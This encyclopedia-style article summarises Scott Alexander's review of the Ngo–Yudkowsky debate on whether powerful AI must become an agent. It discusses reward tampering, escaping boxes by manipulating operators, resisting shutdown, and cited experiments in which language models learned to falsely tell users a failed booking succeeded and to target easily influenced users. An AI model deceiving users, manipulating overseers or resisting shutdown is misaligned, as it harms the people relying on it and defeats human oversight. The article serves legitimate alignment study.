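# Scott Alexander's "Practically-A-Book Review: Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents" (2022)

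## The debate under review: Ngo and Yudkowsky, September 2021

In his blog post "Practically-A-Book Review: Yudkowsky Contra Ngo On Agents" (18 January 2022), Scott Alexander summarizes a debate between two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and mostly sides with Yudkowsky. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether an AI powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe could remain a tool in human hands, or whether that much capability would make it an agent that pursues its own goals.

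Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he helped found in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to Transformer's *Book Review* of one of his later books, he first tried to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), then turned to the dangers once he saw how hard one could be to control. An AGI is a machine that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental tasks. At the time of the debate, Ngo was at OpenAI, which had released the language model GPT-3 in 2020.

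In autumn 2021 MIRI opened several chat channels where its staff could argue with outside researchers about how hard alignment is, that is, getting an AI to do what its makers intend. MIRI (2021) calls the results the Late 2021 Conversations and describes them as deliberately raw. Rob Bensinger edited and posted them as the series *2021 MIRI Conversations* (2021). Ngo and Yudkowsky went first, on 5 and 8 September. Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, and he and Ngo wrote summaries afterwards. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any one argument as his main idea, because he picks his points according to what the other person doubts.

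### The vocabulary

What Alexander calls a tool AI, such as a chess program, does one kind of task well and makes no plans of its own outside that task. What he calls an agent AI chooses its actions to bring about goals in the world. Ngo usually spoke of systems being more or less "agentic". Yudkowsky's word was "consequentialist", by which he meant a system that searches for outputs leading to a chosen outcome, not the moral theory of that name. He gave the example of a person who finds food in one environment and then in a quite different one. He reasoned that something inside the person must in effect be searching for movements that end in food.

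Two training methods also come up throughout. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers inside a neural network in small steps to improve its score. Reinforcement learning lets a system try actions and adjusts it toward the ones that earn more reward. With either method, the trainers choose how to score the system and the training process determines its inner workings, so nobody has written down what the finished system aims at, if it aims at anything.

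### Tool AI before 2021

Nine years earlier, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had urged Yudkowsky's institute to consider the tool idea. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. He described tools and agents as two-step programs that both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky added that a general AI in tool mode could help people work out how to make agents safe, which is close to what Ngo proposed in 2021.

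In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky placed most of the difficulty in the step that agents and planners share. Both need a predictive model of the world that includes the user, and a way of choosing among far more actions than they can examine. He compared the idea that safety work on agents would be useless for planners to the idea that someone who optimizes sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. He also thought human review was a weak safeguard. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein is supposed to cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

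The independent writer Gwern Branwen added in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs may be possible and still be outcompeted by agents. He argued that systems that act for themselves get more done than systems that wait for approval, and that they learn better because they can choose which data to gather and how long to compute.

The fullest case for the tool side came from Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) pictured advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, and treated agents as one optional service. A translation service might draw on enormous knowledge of the world and still have no reason to act on it. Similarly, developers can optimize advice for the results it would produce if the client followed it, without optimizing for the client's agreement. Alexander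 reviewed the report in August 2019, according to the reading list in the wiki entry *Comprehensive AI services*.

Ngo had also read Drexler's report and was not persuaded. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) wrote that the first strongly superhuman AI would most likely be an open-ended agent. He argued that many complex tasks do not split into separate jobs, and that a service coordinating all the others would itself need broad planning abilities. He also thought it would be hard to make powerful services safe individually, or to combine weak ones into a system that could compete with a unified agent. In the 2021 chats he therefore defended a narrower claim than Drexler's, about the first systems to pass human level and what people might do with them in time.

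### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky opened with the premise that, in the best case, there will be a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors have AGI and can decide together not to push it to the point where it destroys the world. After that, too many others will have it. Somebody must therefore use the first AGI before the period ends to perform what he calls a pivotal act, a single feat that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He inferred that the feat needs superhuman ability, because otherwise people could do it now, and he knew of no such feat they could do.

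Yudkowsky's stock example is to build self-replicating nanomachines that work in the open air and use them only to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. He said that he did not plan to do this and that it was not the easiest such act to align. He used it as a stand-in because it had about the right power and was about as politically unacceptable as the act he really had in mind.

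Ngo proposed a different act, having AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought that designing nanomachines was lethally dangerous, but that an AI that solves alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he considered even more dangerous. On 8 September he added that the proposal was circular, because an AI that people could trust with the job would already be aligned. Ngo objected that alignment research belongs to "solving intellectual problems" and not to "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever is written in its code comments.

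The pivotal act premise sets a minimum strength for any AI that counts as an answer, so whenever Ngo described a weaker and safer system, Yudkowsky could agree that it was safe and ask what it was for. He remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo noticed this and said that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". He expected AI of this kind to first produce great wealth and a series of scientific advances, in a world that was taking AGI much more seriously. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could end the world. Neither argued for his timetable at length, and Ngo agreed to work within the premise so that they could discuss minds instead of geopolitics.

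### Whether understanding brings agency

Ngo's central suggestion was that an AI could understand the world much better than people do while being much worse at pursuing goals in it. His first evidence was GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict text. It could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed very little agency. Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex simulated worlds before they could reason.

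Ngo also argued from human evolution. Human ancestors had to keep themselves alive all day, in groups that rewarded the pursuit of power. The genome also passes on almost nothing of what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, a limit Ngo called the genomic bottleneck. Yudkowsky accepted that these pressures made humans more agentic than they would otherwise have been. A network trained on mathematics or science faces none of them. Evolution optimized human brains very little for science and a good deal for outcompeting other people, so Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense, but said that people would still overestimate the gap until they knew what the two abilities have in common.

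Yudkowsky used cars to illustrate what different abilities have in common. He argued that it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because whatever gradient descent finds for driving red cars will nearly work for blue ones. A builder might train the system to refuse blue cars, but it would still have the ability to drive them. His main example was human beings, whose ancestors became good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another. The same brains went on to prove theorems and build nuclear power plants, though evolution had not selected for either. He came nearest to giving a mechanism on 8 September, when he said that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and that an easy way to solve them all is with patterns that overlap and fit together. A training process, he said, will often find such patterns before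 it finds a separate solution for each part.

GPT-3 did not trouble Yudkowsky because he thought it was a mass of memorized shallow patterns, which on his account explained why it lacked both depth and agency. That answer takes away Ngo's best example, but it also makes Yudkowsky's view testable. He suspected that enlarging systems like GPT-3 would not by itself lead to AGI, but said he could be wrong.

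Yudkowsky also told Ngo that anyone who does not know what theorem-proving requires will think mental abilities are more separable than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people lump together abilities whose mechanisms they do not know. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much more likely to assume that any sentient being must both see and hear. Nothing in the chats shows which error is larger.

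### Theorems, science and long tasks

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on mathematics. Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps with one system setting problems for another, and thought it could go far beyond human level without any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove lesser theorems on the way to greater ones, and that something has to direct the search. But he thought an outer program could do this, like the one in DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, and that it might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He therefore found it plausible that people could build a non-agentic, superhuman prover of formal theorems, and much more easily than other superhuman systems. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would switch to that research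 at once.

This concession narrows the dispute considerably. If superhuman work in such a demanding field may not need agency, then difficulty alone does not produce agency, and Yudkowsky's case has to rest on what is special about the tasks that could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo next asked about science, and they found three differences between it and theorem-proving. A computer can check a proof, but people have to read and judge a scientific result. Science requires hypotheses about the real world, so the AI must model that world. Science also often requires experiments, and designing one is a form of planning because it involves searching for a set-up whose outcome will distinguish between rival hypotheses.

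Ngo thought these were matters of degree. He saw reading a file of particle collider results as very different from steering a body through a room, and thought an AI might be able to reason a little about its own effects without being able to do so a lot. Yudkowsky granted that an AI would be safer doing science only on data it had no part in producing than doing active science, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only the former. He doubted Ngo's point about degrees, saying that asking people in the sixteenth century for a single mRNA vaccine is not much different from asking them for millions, because the underlying facilities are the hard part.

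As an example of what a little agency might look like, Ngo described an AI trained to run experiments lasting hours or days. Its training never rewarded long-term memory, so it reasons well over that span but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, much as GPT-3 lost track of long texts. Yudkowsky counted such limits among the sensible precautions but did not trust them to hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), worked on about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold increase unsurprising, and Yudkowsky said that a hundredfold one would not surprise him either.

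### The hypothetical planner

On 8 September, Ngo proposed a system that plans far better than any person but only writes its plans down for people to look at. Such a system is a kind of oracle, an AI that answers questions or drafts plans and leaves the acting to others. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in adding this human step. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, he argued, it hardly matters whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. He also asked what criterion the system would use to select the plans that people see.

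Ngo guessed at the worry behind the question: feedback on plans may teach a system to produce plans that get good feedback, which are not always good plans. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be a problem and said that his objection did not depend on it. Suppose the trainers get exactly what they ask for. A plan that works is still a path through time to a particular outcome, and the system has still searched for it. A planner that was not consequentialist about its plans would be "nonwet water". (A long exchange about which parts of a cat's brain do the searching, when the cat hunts a mouse, belongs to the same stretch of the conversation.)

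Ngo then drew the distinction that is central to Alexander's post. He imagined a system that receives a description of a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. If the situation is hypothetical, the plan is still consequentialist in the sense that it would achieve the goal if someone in that situation followed it, but the system is not trying to achieve anything in its actual situation. In his summary of 10 September, Ngo described consequentialism as problem-solving skill plus the use of that skill to choose actions that achieve goals. His hypothetical planner has only the skill.

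Yudkowsky called this a coherent thing to try to build, and said it would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". Ngo's summary of the exchange used the weaker phrase "slightly safer". Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce it. Natural selection favored people who left descendants but did not produce people who care only about descendants. Similarly, gradient descent on imaginary problems might produce something that does not care only about imaginary problems. Even a planner that did care only about them might write something for an imagined case that would kill its operators or corrupt their thinking in the real world. Anyone could also describe the actual world to it as a hypothetical, and without any internal change it would then be the dangerous consequentialist that Ngo had hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger came from the structure of planning,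 not from caring about reality.

Soares said he expected some readers to object that, even when it works on real problems, the planner only describes plans, whereas the feared agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but said the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing, and is therefore likely to be dangerous in many ways itself. A shell command is an instruction to a computer's operating system, so a person could add that line outside the planner by connecting its output to something that acts. Alexander later based a thought experiment about GPT-∞, an infinitely good text predictor, on this remark.

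The remark combines two claims. The first, that the planner would be easy to convert into something dangerous, is hard to dispute. The second, that the planner is dangerous as it stands, does not follow from the first. A missile's guidance computer is harmless on a workbench, even if connecting one cable would let it guide a missile. Yudkowsky based the second claim on how hard the plan would be to find. He said he could write a program that very safely printed an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. The program would be both safe and useless because finding that plan took no work. A plan that could actually save the world would be hard to find. He argued that any system that found one would have had to understand many complicated things and steer accurately among them, and would be very dangerous if it were steering anywhere other than exactly where people hoped.

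Ngo did not deny this for AI of unlimited power. He was asking about systems just able to do research beyond human reach, and he thought that part of a plan involved cooperating with the people who carry it out and part involved working against them. Yudkowsky compared this to a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part. Ngo conceded that the parts were neither different in kind nor separable, but said one could be much larger than the other. He asked whether training could make a system spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would execute the plan. He noted that evolution had left humans with a real internal split between moving about and thinking, though the two are not fundamentally different categories of action.

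Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. This rebuts the 1% figure, but Ngo had offered it as an illustration, and he was asking whether training can shift the balance at all. Yudkowsky came closer to answering that in a comment on Ngo's summary. He said that the methods people come up with first, in the three months or two years available, would not work, without claiming that no method could.

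Later that day Ngo suggested making the question more precise by comparing how much extra reward an AI nanoengineer would earn by starting to model people with how much it would earn by getting better at nanoengineering. If the second is always larger, training creates little pressure to produce a manipulator. Yudkowsky answered that human abilities did not arise that way, since nobody's ancestors gained fitness from nuclear power plants. Ngo thought the example applied only to creatures under something like the genomic bottleneck. They had discussed this before and moved on, leaving the most testable form of the disagreement unresolved.

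### Where they stopped

By the end, both men accepted that AI already outperformed people at many tasks without a search general enough to attempt a takeover. Ngo asked where ability becomes dangerous between human-level chess playing and human-level galaxy colonizing. Yudkowsky answered that the danger lies in generality, which comes from being able to learn new domains. Ngo then asked how designing nanotechnology differs from predicting how proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 already did safely. Yudkowsky thought this might be a real crux. He said that if the two tasks did not differ in kind, a successor to AlphaFold might design nanotechnology safely. He did not believe this, but he thought one of the more plausible miracles was an AI that could do only nanoengineering, built up from shallow patterns and with no general understanding of a world containing people.

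Ngo and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what the AI would have to do. Ngo mentioned two gentler acts: monitoring AI projects closely enough for the United States and China to work together, and producing strong enough evidence of danger to make leaders slow down. Yudkowsky called the first politically unrealistic and said the second amounted to superhuman manipulation, about the worst domain for trying to align anything. In notes of 12 September, Soares used lasers as a metaphor for plans that force history into a narrow band. He guessed that Ngo might accept most of what Yudkowsky said about such plans while believing that the world could be saved without them.

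They also disagreed about method. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one very abstract idea, as he had earlier with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps redesigning itself to be smarter. Yudkowsky replied that this might be what failing to understand an abstraction feels like. According to MIRI's summary of their later session on 14 September, Ngo was still sceptical that "consequentialism" was of much use for predicting what an AI capable of a pivotal act would be like.

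## What the post argues, January 2022

Alexander wrote the post for readers who would not get through the transcript, which he warns is very long. He begins by saying that large laboratories and universities now have safety teams that report slow but encouraging progress, while Yudkowsky tells them their plans will fail. Yudkowsky compares arguing with them to arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines, who answer each refutation by adding a few more pulleys.

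### The assumptions and the reward counter

Alexander says that Yudkowsky and Ngo both accept some very strong assumptions, "if only for the sake of argument". They assume that superintelligent AI may arrive soon and suddenly, that a sufficiently advanced one could destroy the world if it wanted to, perhaps by bribing a laboratory to make a bioweapon or tricking an army into starting a nuclear war, and that AIs will probably malfunction catastrophically unless someone has specifically programmed them not to. The qualification matters for Ngo, who had told Yudkowsky that he was fairly uncertain how hard alignment would be, and that on some important questions the last decade's evidence made it look easier.

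Alexander explains the fear of malfunction with a story about a chess AI. Its trainers tell it to make a number in its memory as high as possible, and they raise the number each time it wins. This works only while the AI cannot change the number itself. Once changing the number is easier than winning at chess, the AI would rather do that. But people might stop it, and their atoms could be made into chips for storing a longer number. So the AI looks like a good chess player until it is strong enough to get away with killing everyone, and then it sets the number itself.

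This story does not come from the transcript, and Alexander says that neither man is committed to it. He offers alternatives: the AI may have learned to make people press a reward button, or to like boards with more white pieces than black ones. In each case the trainers know what they rewarded but not what the system learned from it, much as evolution selected for having children and people came to want sex. Yudkowsky did make this general point in the chats. The version with the counter needs further assumptions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows that a reward maximizer has an incentive to alter its reward function once that function is a changeable part of the world. But the paper also describes agents without this incentive, which judge imagined futures by their current reward function.

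### The case for tools

After introducing the pivotal act, Alexander asks why anyone would build an agent at all. A self-driving car cannot wish it could play chess and drive to a chess club to learn. Someone who wants to cure cancer could likewise build a cancer-curing program without "a creepy ghost in the shell". But somebody else would still build an agent, so Alexander considers a tool that stops them. It might design the GPU-melting nanomachines or just answer how best to prevent other people from making agents.

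He thinks history strongly supports this idea, because tools have kept improving for decades without becoming agents. His example is Douglas Hofstadter, who guessed in 1979 that any program able to beat the best chess players would be intelligent enough to give up chess for philosophy. The computer scientist Ernest Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, and there the bored program wants to talk about poetry, not philosophy. Davis says IBM's Deep Blue thoroughly disproved the prediction, because it played superbly but could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one. He also thinks Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Garry Kasparov had just beaten Deep Blue and, in Davis's view, did so by stepping outside the game to see where the program was weak. Chess therefore shows that one task that seemed to need general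 intelligence did not, but it leaves open whether other tasks do.

Alexander treats Ngo's side as partly a restatement of Drexler's case for AI services. He reports that Drexler's argument convinced him when he first read it and that Yudkowsky has now "unconvinced" him. His 2019 review of Drexler's report was more hesitant. He wrote that the ideas now seemed like common sense, but that he did not have "much of a conclusion either way". The review already raised doubts that the debate with Ngo later strengthened. Alexander wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, in which case they could arrive first, perhaps without their designers noticing. He also asked whether systems that choose what to look at and read would eventually outperform systems that do not.

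The counterargument that moved Alexander starts from Yudkowsky's view that current tools are masses of memorized shallow patterns. Alexander's example is a language model that completes "e equals m c" with "squared" without deeply understanding relativity. In this view, deeper ability comes from systems with parts that search. A chess engine already has such parts, since it looks several moves ahead and has subgoals like capturing the queen. It is not an agent, because it does not try to learn new facts about the world, but the same kind of training applied to something smarter could produce one.

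### The box and the imaginary world

Alexander then quotes Ngo's description of a hypothetical planner and finds two safety features in it. First, the planner is in a box, so it can write plans but has no means of carrying them out. Second, it does not seem to realize that the real universe exists. It would plan the defeat of Voldemort in the world of Harry Potter much as it would plan the end of world hunger.

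Alexander gives two arguments against AI boxing, the idea of keeping an AI safe by limiting the channels through which it can affect the world. The first is that an AI that can send text to people can manipulate them into doing what it wants. The second is that a pivotal plan will be beyond human understanding, because people would already have thought of any safe and easy one. The AI may hand over a design for nanomachines, and Alexander asks, "How good are you at reading nanomachine schematics?" Its operators would have to check that the design does what they asked.

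The argument from manipulation assumes that the AI has goals, the point Ngo and Yudkowsky were disputing. It shows that a box would not hold an agent, but gives no reason to think that a planner is an agent. The argument from checking does not need this assumption, because a design that nobody can read may be deadly because of a simple mistake. Yudkowsky had made the same point about DNA sequences in 2012. Alexander believes Ngo mostly agrees and does not rely much on the box.

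Alexander says Yudkowsky considers the planner's ignorance of the real world "slightly better than nothing". This is harsher than Yudkowsky's own phrase, "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", but Alexander quotes the full passage, including Yudkowsky's reasons, directly afterwards.

### GPT-∞

Alexander illustrates the danger of such a planner with GPT-∞, a hypothetical system like GPT-3 except that it is infinitely good at continuing a text. His argument has four steps.

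1. Someone gives GPT-∞ the opening of a paper that completely solves the alignment problem. Since it continues any text perfectly, it writes the real solution. A text predictor, apparently a pure tool, has performed a pivotal act.
2. Someone now gives it the opening of a list of actions that a malevolent superintelligent agent took in the world's current situation. By the same assumption, it predicts every action correctly.
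3. To do this, GPT-∞ must contain a completely accurate model of a malevolent agent.
4. It would become that agent if something connected the model to its output. Training might do so by accident, if the agent would earn more reward than the well-behaved tool.

Alexander attributes the first step to an imagined Ngo. The real Ngo did not propose it, but on 5 September Yudkowsky had briefly dismissed the idea of a pivotal act made entirely of text prediction. He said the plan does not help because predicting text about deep, agentic reasoning requires fully general abilities. Alexander turns that remark into a story in the second and third steps. He admits that this is less bad than many superintelligence scenarios, because GPT-∞ is not trying to make the connection.

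Alexander thinks this connection is what Yudkowsky meant by "one line of outer shell command". In the chats, that line was outside the planner, where a person could add it. Alexander moves it inside the network, where gradient descent would have to create it. This combines the shell command remark with Yudkowsky's separate worry that training may not produce the planner its designers had in mind. The combined claim is harder to establish, because it requires a training process that favors the connection rather than just one careless person to add the line.

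### A worked test of the last step

Alexander says he is assuming that the agent would get more reward. He also describes AI training as "blind groping towards reward", even where people call the reward "predictive accuracy". Whether his assumption holds depends on what the trainers score, as a small example with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose a predictor's trainers show it a recipe written years ago and hide the next word, "flour". The loss, the penalty that training reduces, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave to "flour". If *p* is 0.8 the loss is 0.22, and if *p* is 0.99 the loss is 0.01. The recipe stays the same whatever the predictor does, so the predictor cannot lower its loss by acting on the world. Now suppose a model of a malevolent agent takes over the output and writes whatever serves the agent's ends. It might give "flour" a probability of 0.01.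 The loss is then 4.6, and gradient descent weakens the agent's connection to the output. The agent could avoid this only by predicting "flour" as well as the plain predictor, and then their losses would be equal. Alexander starts from GPT-3, which learned from fixed text of this kind, so in that case the agent has no advantage in reward.

The result changes if predictions can affect the text or events used to score them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors flee, the company fails, and the system gets a perfect score. They propose scoring the system on what would have happened if nobody had read its answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explores a similar remedy of asking a predictor about a world where people never see its predictions. One difficulty is that the predictor may predict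 that other predictors exist in that world, with readers who do act on their predictions.

Now take a planner whose trainers reward it whenever a person approves its plan. Suppose people approve 90% of manipulative plans and 70% of honest ones. If a share *m* of its plans is manipulative, its average score is

0.9*m* + 0.7(1 − *m*) = 0.7 + 0.2*m*.

The score rises with *m*, from 0.70 for a fully honest planner to 0.90 for a fully manipulative one. If training works by adjusting the log-odds of a manipulative plan, the push toward manipulation is 0.2*m*(1 − *m*). The push is about 0.002 when 1% of the plans are manipulative and 0.05 when half are. It is zero if the planner never tries to manipulate, because training then has nothing to reinforce. If reviewers got better at spotting manipulation and approved only 60% of such plans, the push would reverse. This is close to the comparison of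 rewards that Ngo suggested on 8 September.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran an experiment much like the planner example, training a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. It behaved well almost all the time at first, but found these strategies by random variation within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users in a therapy task were easy to influence, it learned to pick them out and treated the others normally. The experimenters built the weakness into their simulated users, so the experiment doesn't measure how often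 real approval would reward manipulation. It does show that a model far too weak to contain a perfect superintelligent agent can learn manipulation from approval, so this part of the worry doesn't depend on GPT-∞.

The two kinds of training can also be combined. As Williams and colleagues note, developers usually train a language model to predict text and then optimize it on feedback. The model could therefore learn to simulate manipulative characters in the first stage, when acting like one everywhere brings no benefit, and then be rewarded for manipulation in the second. Alexander's last step is most plausible for a system trained this way.

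The arithmetic compares scores, but a predictor with no aims and an agent that predicts equally well for reasons of its own have the same loss on the training text, and they may act differently elsewhere. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe the same problem in reinforcement learning. A model that follows its grader's judgment and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell the two apart, they trained copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader's preferences. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke a promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For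 an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. In a simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait that tended to accompany quality also became more common. *Physics of RL* uses another toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it starts out rare. Yudkowsky had reasoned similarly when he said that nobody's ancestors gained fitness from nuclear power plants. If agency tends to come with the abilities that training rewards, it could spread even where it adds nothing to the score. The simulations show that a trait can spread this way, but they don't measure how closely agency and ability go together in real networks.

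### The cat and willpower

Alexander next discusses a part of the debate that interested him for reasons "totally unrelated to AI". Ngo had asked where in a cat the search for ways to catch a mouse takes place. Yudkowsky answered that it is spread through the brain, because failing to catch a mouse may cause small adjustments all over it. The visual cortex is not part of the search to the extent that failure leaves it unchanged. Ngo then proposed three levels of consequentialism in animals: evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky preferred to describe reinforcement learning and planning as local rules that evolution had produced, the first updating on success and failure and the second searching through imagined plans.

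This seemed to Alexander to answer his old question of how a brain chooses between an impulse and a considered plan. His example is a heroin addict deciding whether to spend his last dollar on heroin or on food for his child. *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* (Alexander, 2021) had described instinct and conscious reasoning as submitting competing evidence to the basal ganglia, the brain structure that selects actions, and suggested that evolution had set the weight each receives. From the cat passage, Alexander infers that past reward sets this weight. On this view, impulses and considered plans are both just plans, and whichever kind has been rewarded before grows stronger, as with a choice between McDonald's and Pizza Hut. He calls this Yudkowsky's implied answer, though Yudkowsky had not mentioned willpower.

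Alexander took the idea further about two weeks later in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022). If lions maul someone on a trip, the brain should become less inclined to plan such trips. But if the visual cortex learned the same way, it would stop recognizing lions, since seeing one is always unpleasant. He therefore distinguishes parts of the brain that reward can train from parts it must not train. He speculates that people deceive themselves about taxes or politics when thinking about these subjects relies partly on the trainable parts.

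Readers objected that reinforcement learning, properly understood, would favor seeing the lion, because being eaten is worse than having a ruined day. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander replied with the example of an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day and never sells. Seeing a red arrow, which marks a price drop, always hurts, and the investor faces no penalty for misreading it, yet does not begin to see green arrows. Alexander conceded that reward might still shape vision at the level of broad principles.

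Alexander later applied the willpower idea to AI. *Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests that gradient descent may first give an AI something like instincts and only later a planning module. At first the instincts would work better and would usually override the planning module. Such an AI would be a weak-willed agent, which is closer to Ngo's picture of systems that are agentic to different degrees than to the choice between tool and agent in Alexander's first post.

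### The verdict

Alexander ends by siding with Yudkowsky. He expects that dangerous future AIs "will probably be some kind of reward-seeking agent". Developers can try to restrict what such an AI seeks, but they have to do it through gradient descent, which nobody can see into. He calls agents "attractors" among minds that are very effective at doing things for people, meaning that training will tend to produce them even if nobody intends it, unless people find a way to prevent this.

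Alexander found the debate conceptual rather than probabilistic. It convinced him that oracles can become agents by accident, but he could not say whether the chance was 50% or 99%. He also did not know whether there is a range of intelligence in which a boxed AI is smart enough to be useful but not smart enough to escape, or how likely the first boxed AI is to fall in that range. Ngo raised this question in the chats, and the post leaves it unanswered. This uncertainty is in some tension with the attractor passage, where Alexander writes that people will "probably end up there by accident". The post does not justify "probably", because it argues that this can happen but not how often it would.

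Alexander asked Yudkowsky about the odds. Yudkowsky replied that anything that seems 99% likely to work, even to an excellent pessimist, has perhaps a 50% chance of working in real life, and that something "some loony optimist" rates at 60% has less than a 1% chance. These figures are advice about how far to discount confidence in a safety plan, not estimates of the probability that a particular kind of oracle will become an agent.

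### The post beside the transcript

Alexander quotes the exchange about the hypothetical planner only up to the shell command remark. He leaves out Ngo's question about a planner that spends 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulation. He also leaves out Ngo's agreement that for extremely advanced systems the nature of the task matters more than how the system does it, and Ngo's reminder that he was talking about weaker systems. Without these passages, the post can present the dispute as being about whether the winning streak of tools "can continue forever", with Ngo hopeful that it might, though Ngo had not claimed that. GPT-∞ makes the problem worse, because an infinitely capable predictor is one of the extremely advanced systems that Ngo had set aside.

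The post also simplifies Yudkowsky's position, omitting his comparison of red and blue cars and his concession that a superhuman theorem-prover might not need to be an agent. A reader of the post alone could easily conclude that he thought any sufficiently impressive tool would become an agent, but his argument was about the tasks that might save the world.

Alexander's vocabulary adds to this. He quotes Ngo's distinction between making consequentialist plans and being a consequentialist, then immediately says that both men use "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like", which would erase the distinction. He also writes that humans went from handaxes to theorems because they have "a consequentialist drive to seek coherence". Yudkowsky had explained the same history by brain structures that turned out to be useful for many tasks, and he had warned against treating the danger as a matter of whether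 drives are present.

Yudkowsky asked people not to name his "main" idea, and to report what he had said instead of guessing what he thinks. Alexander never calls any argument Yudkowsky's main one, and he marks several of his interpretations with "I think". But he does guess what Yudkowsky thinks, most importantly when he writes that he thinks "Eliezer's fear" is that training will blindly grope toward reward and complete the circuit inside GPT-∞.

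## Replies from readers and researchers, 2022 and 2023

Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued at length in the post's comments, and many asked whether a computer could be conscious or feel anger. One replied that this doesn't affect the danger, because a program that can plan might kill people whether or not it feels anything. Other comments addressed the post's own argument, including the case for tools.

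### How general a tool has to be

One reader asked why anyone would need so much generality, when a program that cures cancer already seems useful. Someone replied that people might point a specialized AI at cancer, as they had at protein folding, but that "cure cancer" is not a well-defined mathematical problem. The program would have to understand large parts of biology, weigh evidence, and perhaps know something about society too, since a treatment that costs a billion dollars per person would be little use. The writer argued that at some point building general intelligence becomes easier than building all these abilities separately, but did not know whether that point comes before or after a cure for cancer.

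Another reader thought developers could narrow the job. A tool could keep sampling new COVID variants and design a vaccine against each spike protein, and a similar routine might work for cancer. A critic replied that "sample" and "create vaccines" stand for hundreds of problems that people have already solved. Edward Jenner could not have given that instruction, because he had no concept of a vaccine. The next reply pointed out that a tool can still take over the repetitive part once people have solved the rest. Both points seem right, and together they restate the disagreement over AlphaFold. Tools do well when people have already broken the problem into parts, and on Yudkowsky's premise nobody has done that for a pivotal act.

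A tool can also do harm without being an agent. In one reader's example, an AI trained to kill cancer cells designs a drug that works but causes muscular dystrophy ten years later. The AI picks that drug because it is the easiest to design and training did not penalize harm that appears so late, not because it prefers muscular dystrophy.

### Shutdown

Alexander describes a chess AI that gets rid of the people who might stop it. A reader conceded that self-preservation is useless to a program whose whole world is a Go board, but argued that it helps with almost any goal in the real world. An AI whose goal is to collect paperclips would get none if it let people switch it off and perhaps 10³³ if it stopped them.

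This comparison starts with an AI that already has a goal about the future of the world, so it cannot show that a Go program would acquire one. Another reader warned that the formal results on power-seeking do not cover every case, even among AIs that plan. Depending on the set-up, nearly all agents, some of them, or almost none seek power. The share is higher when agents give more weight to the distant future.

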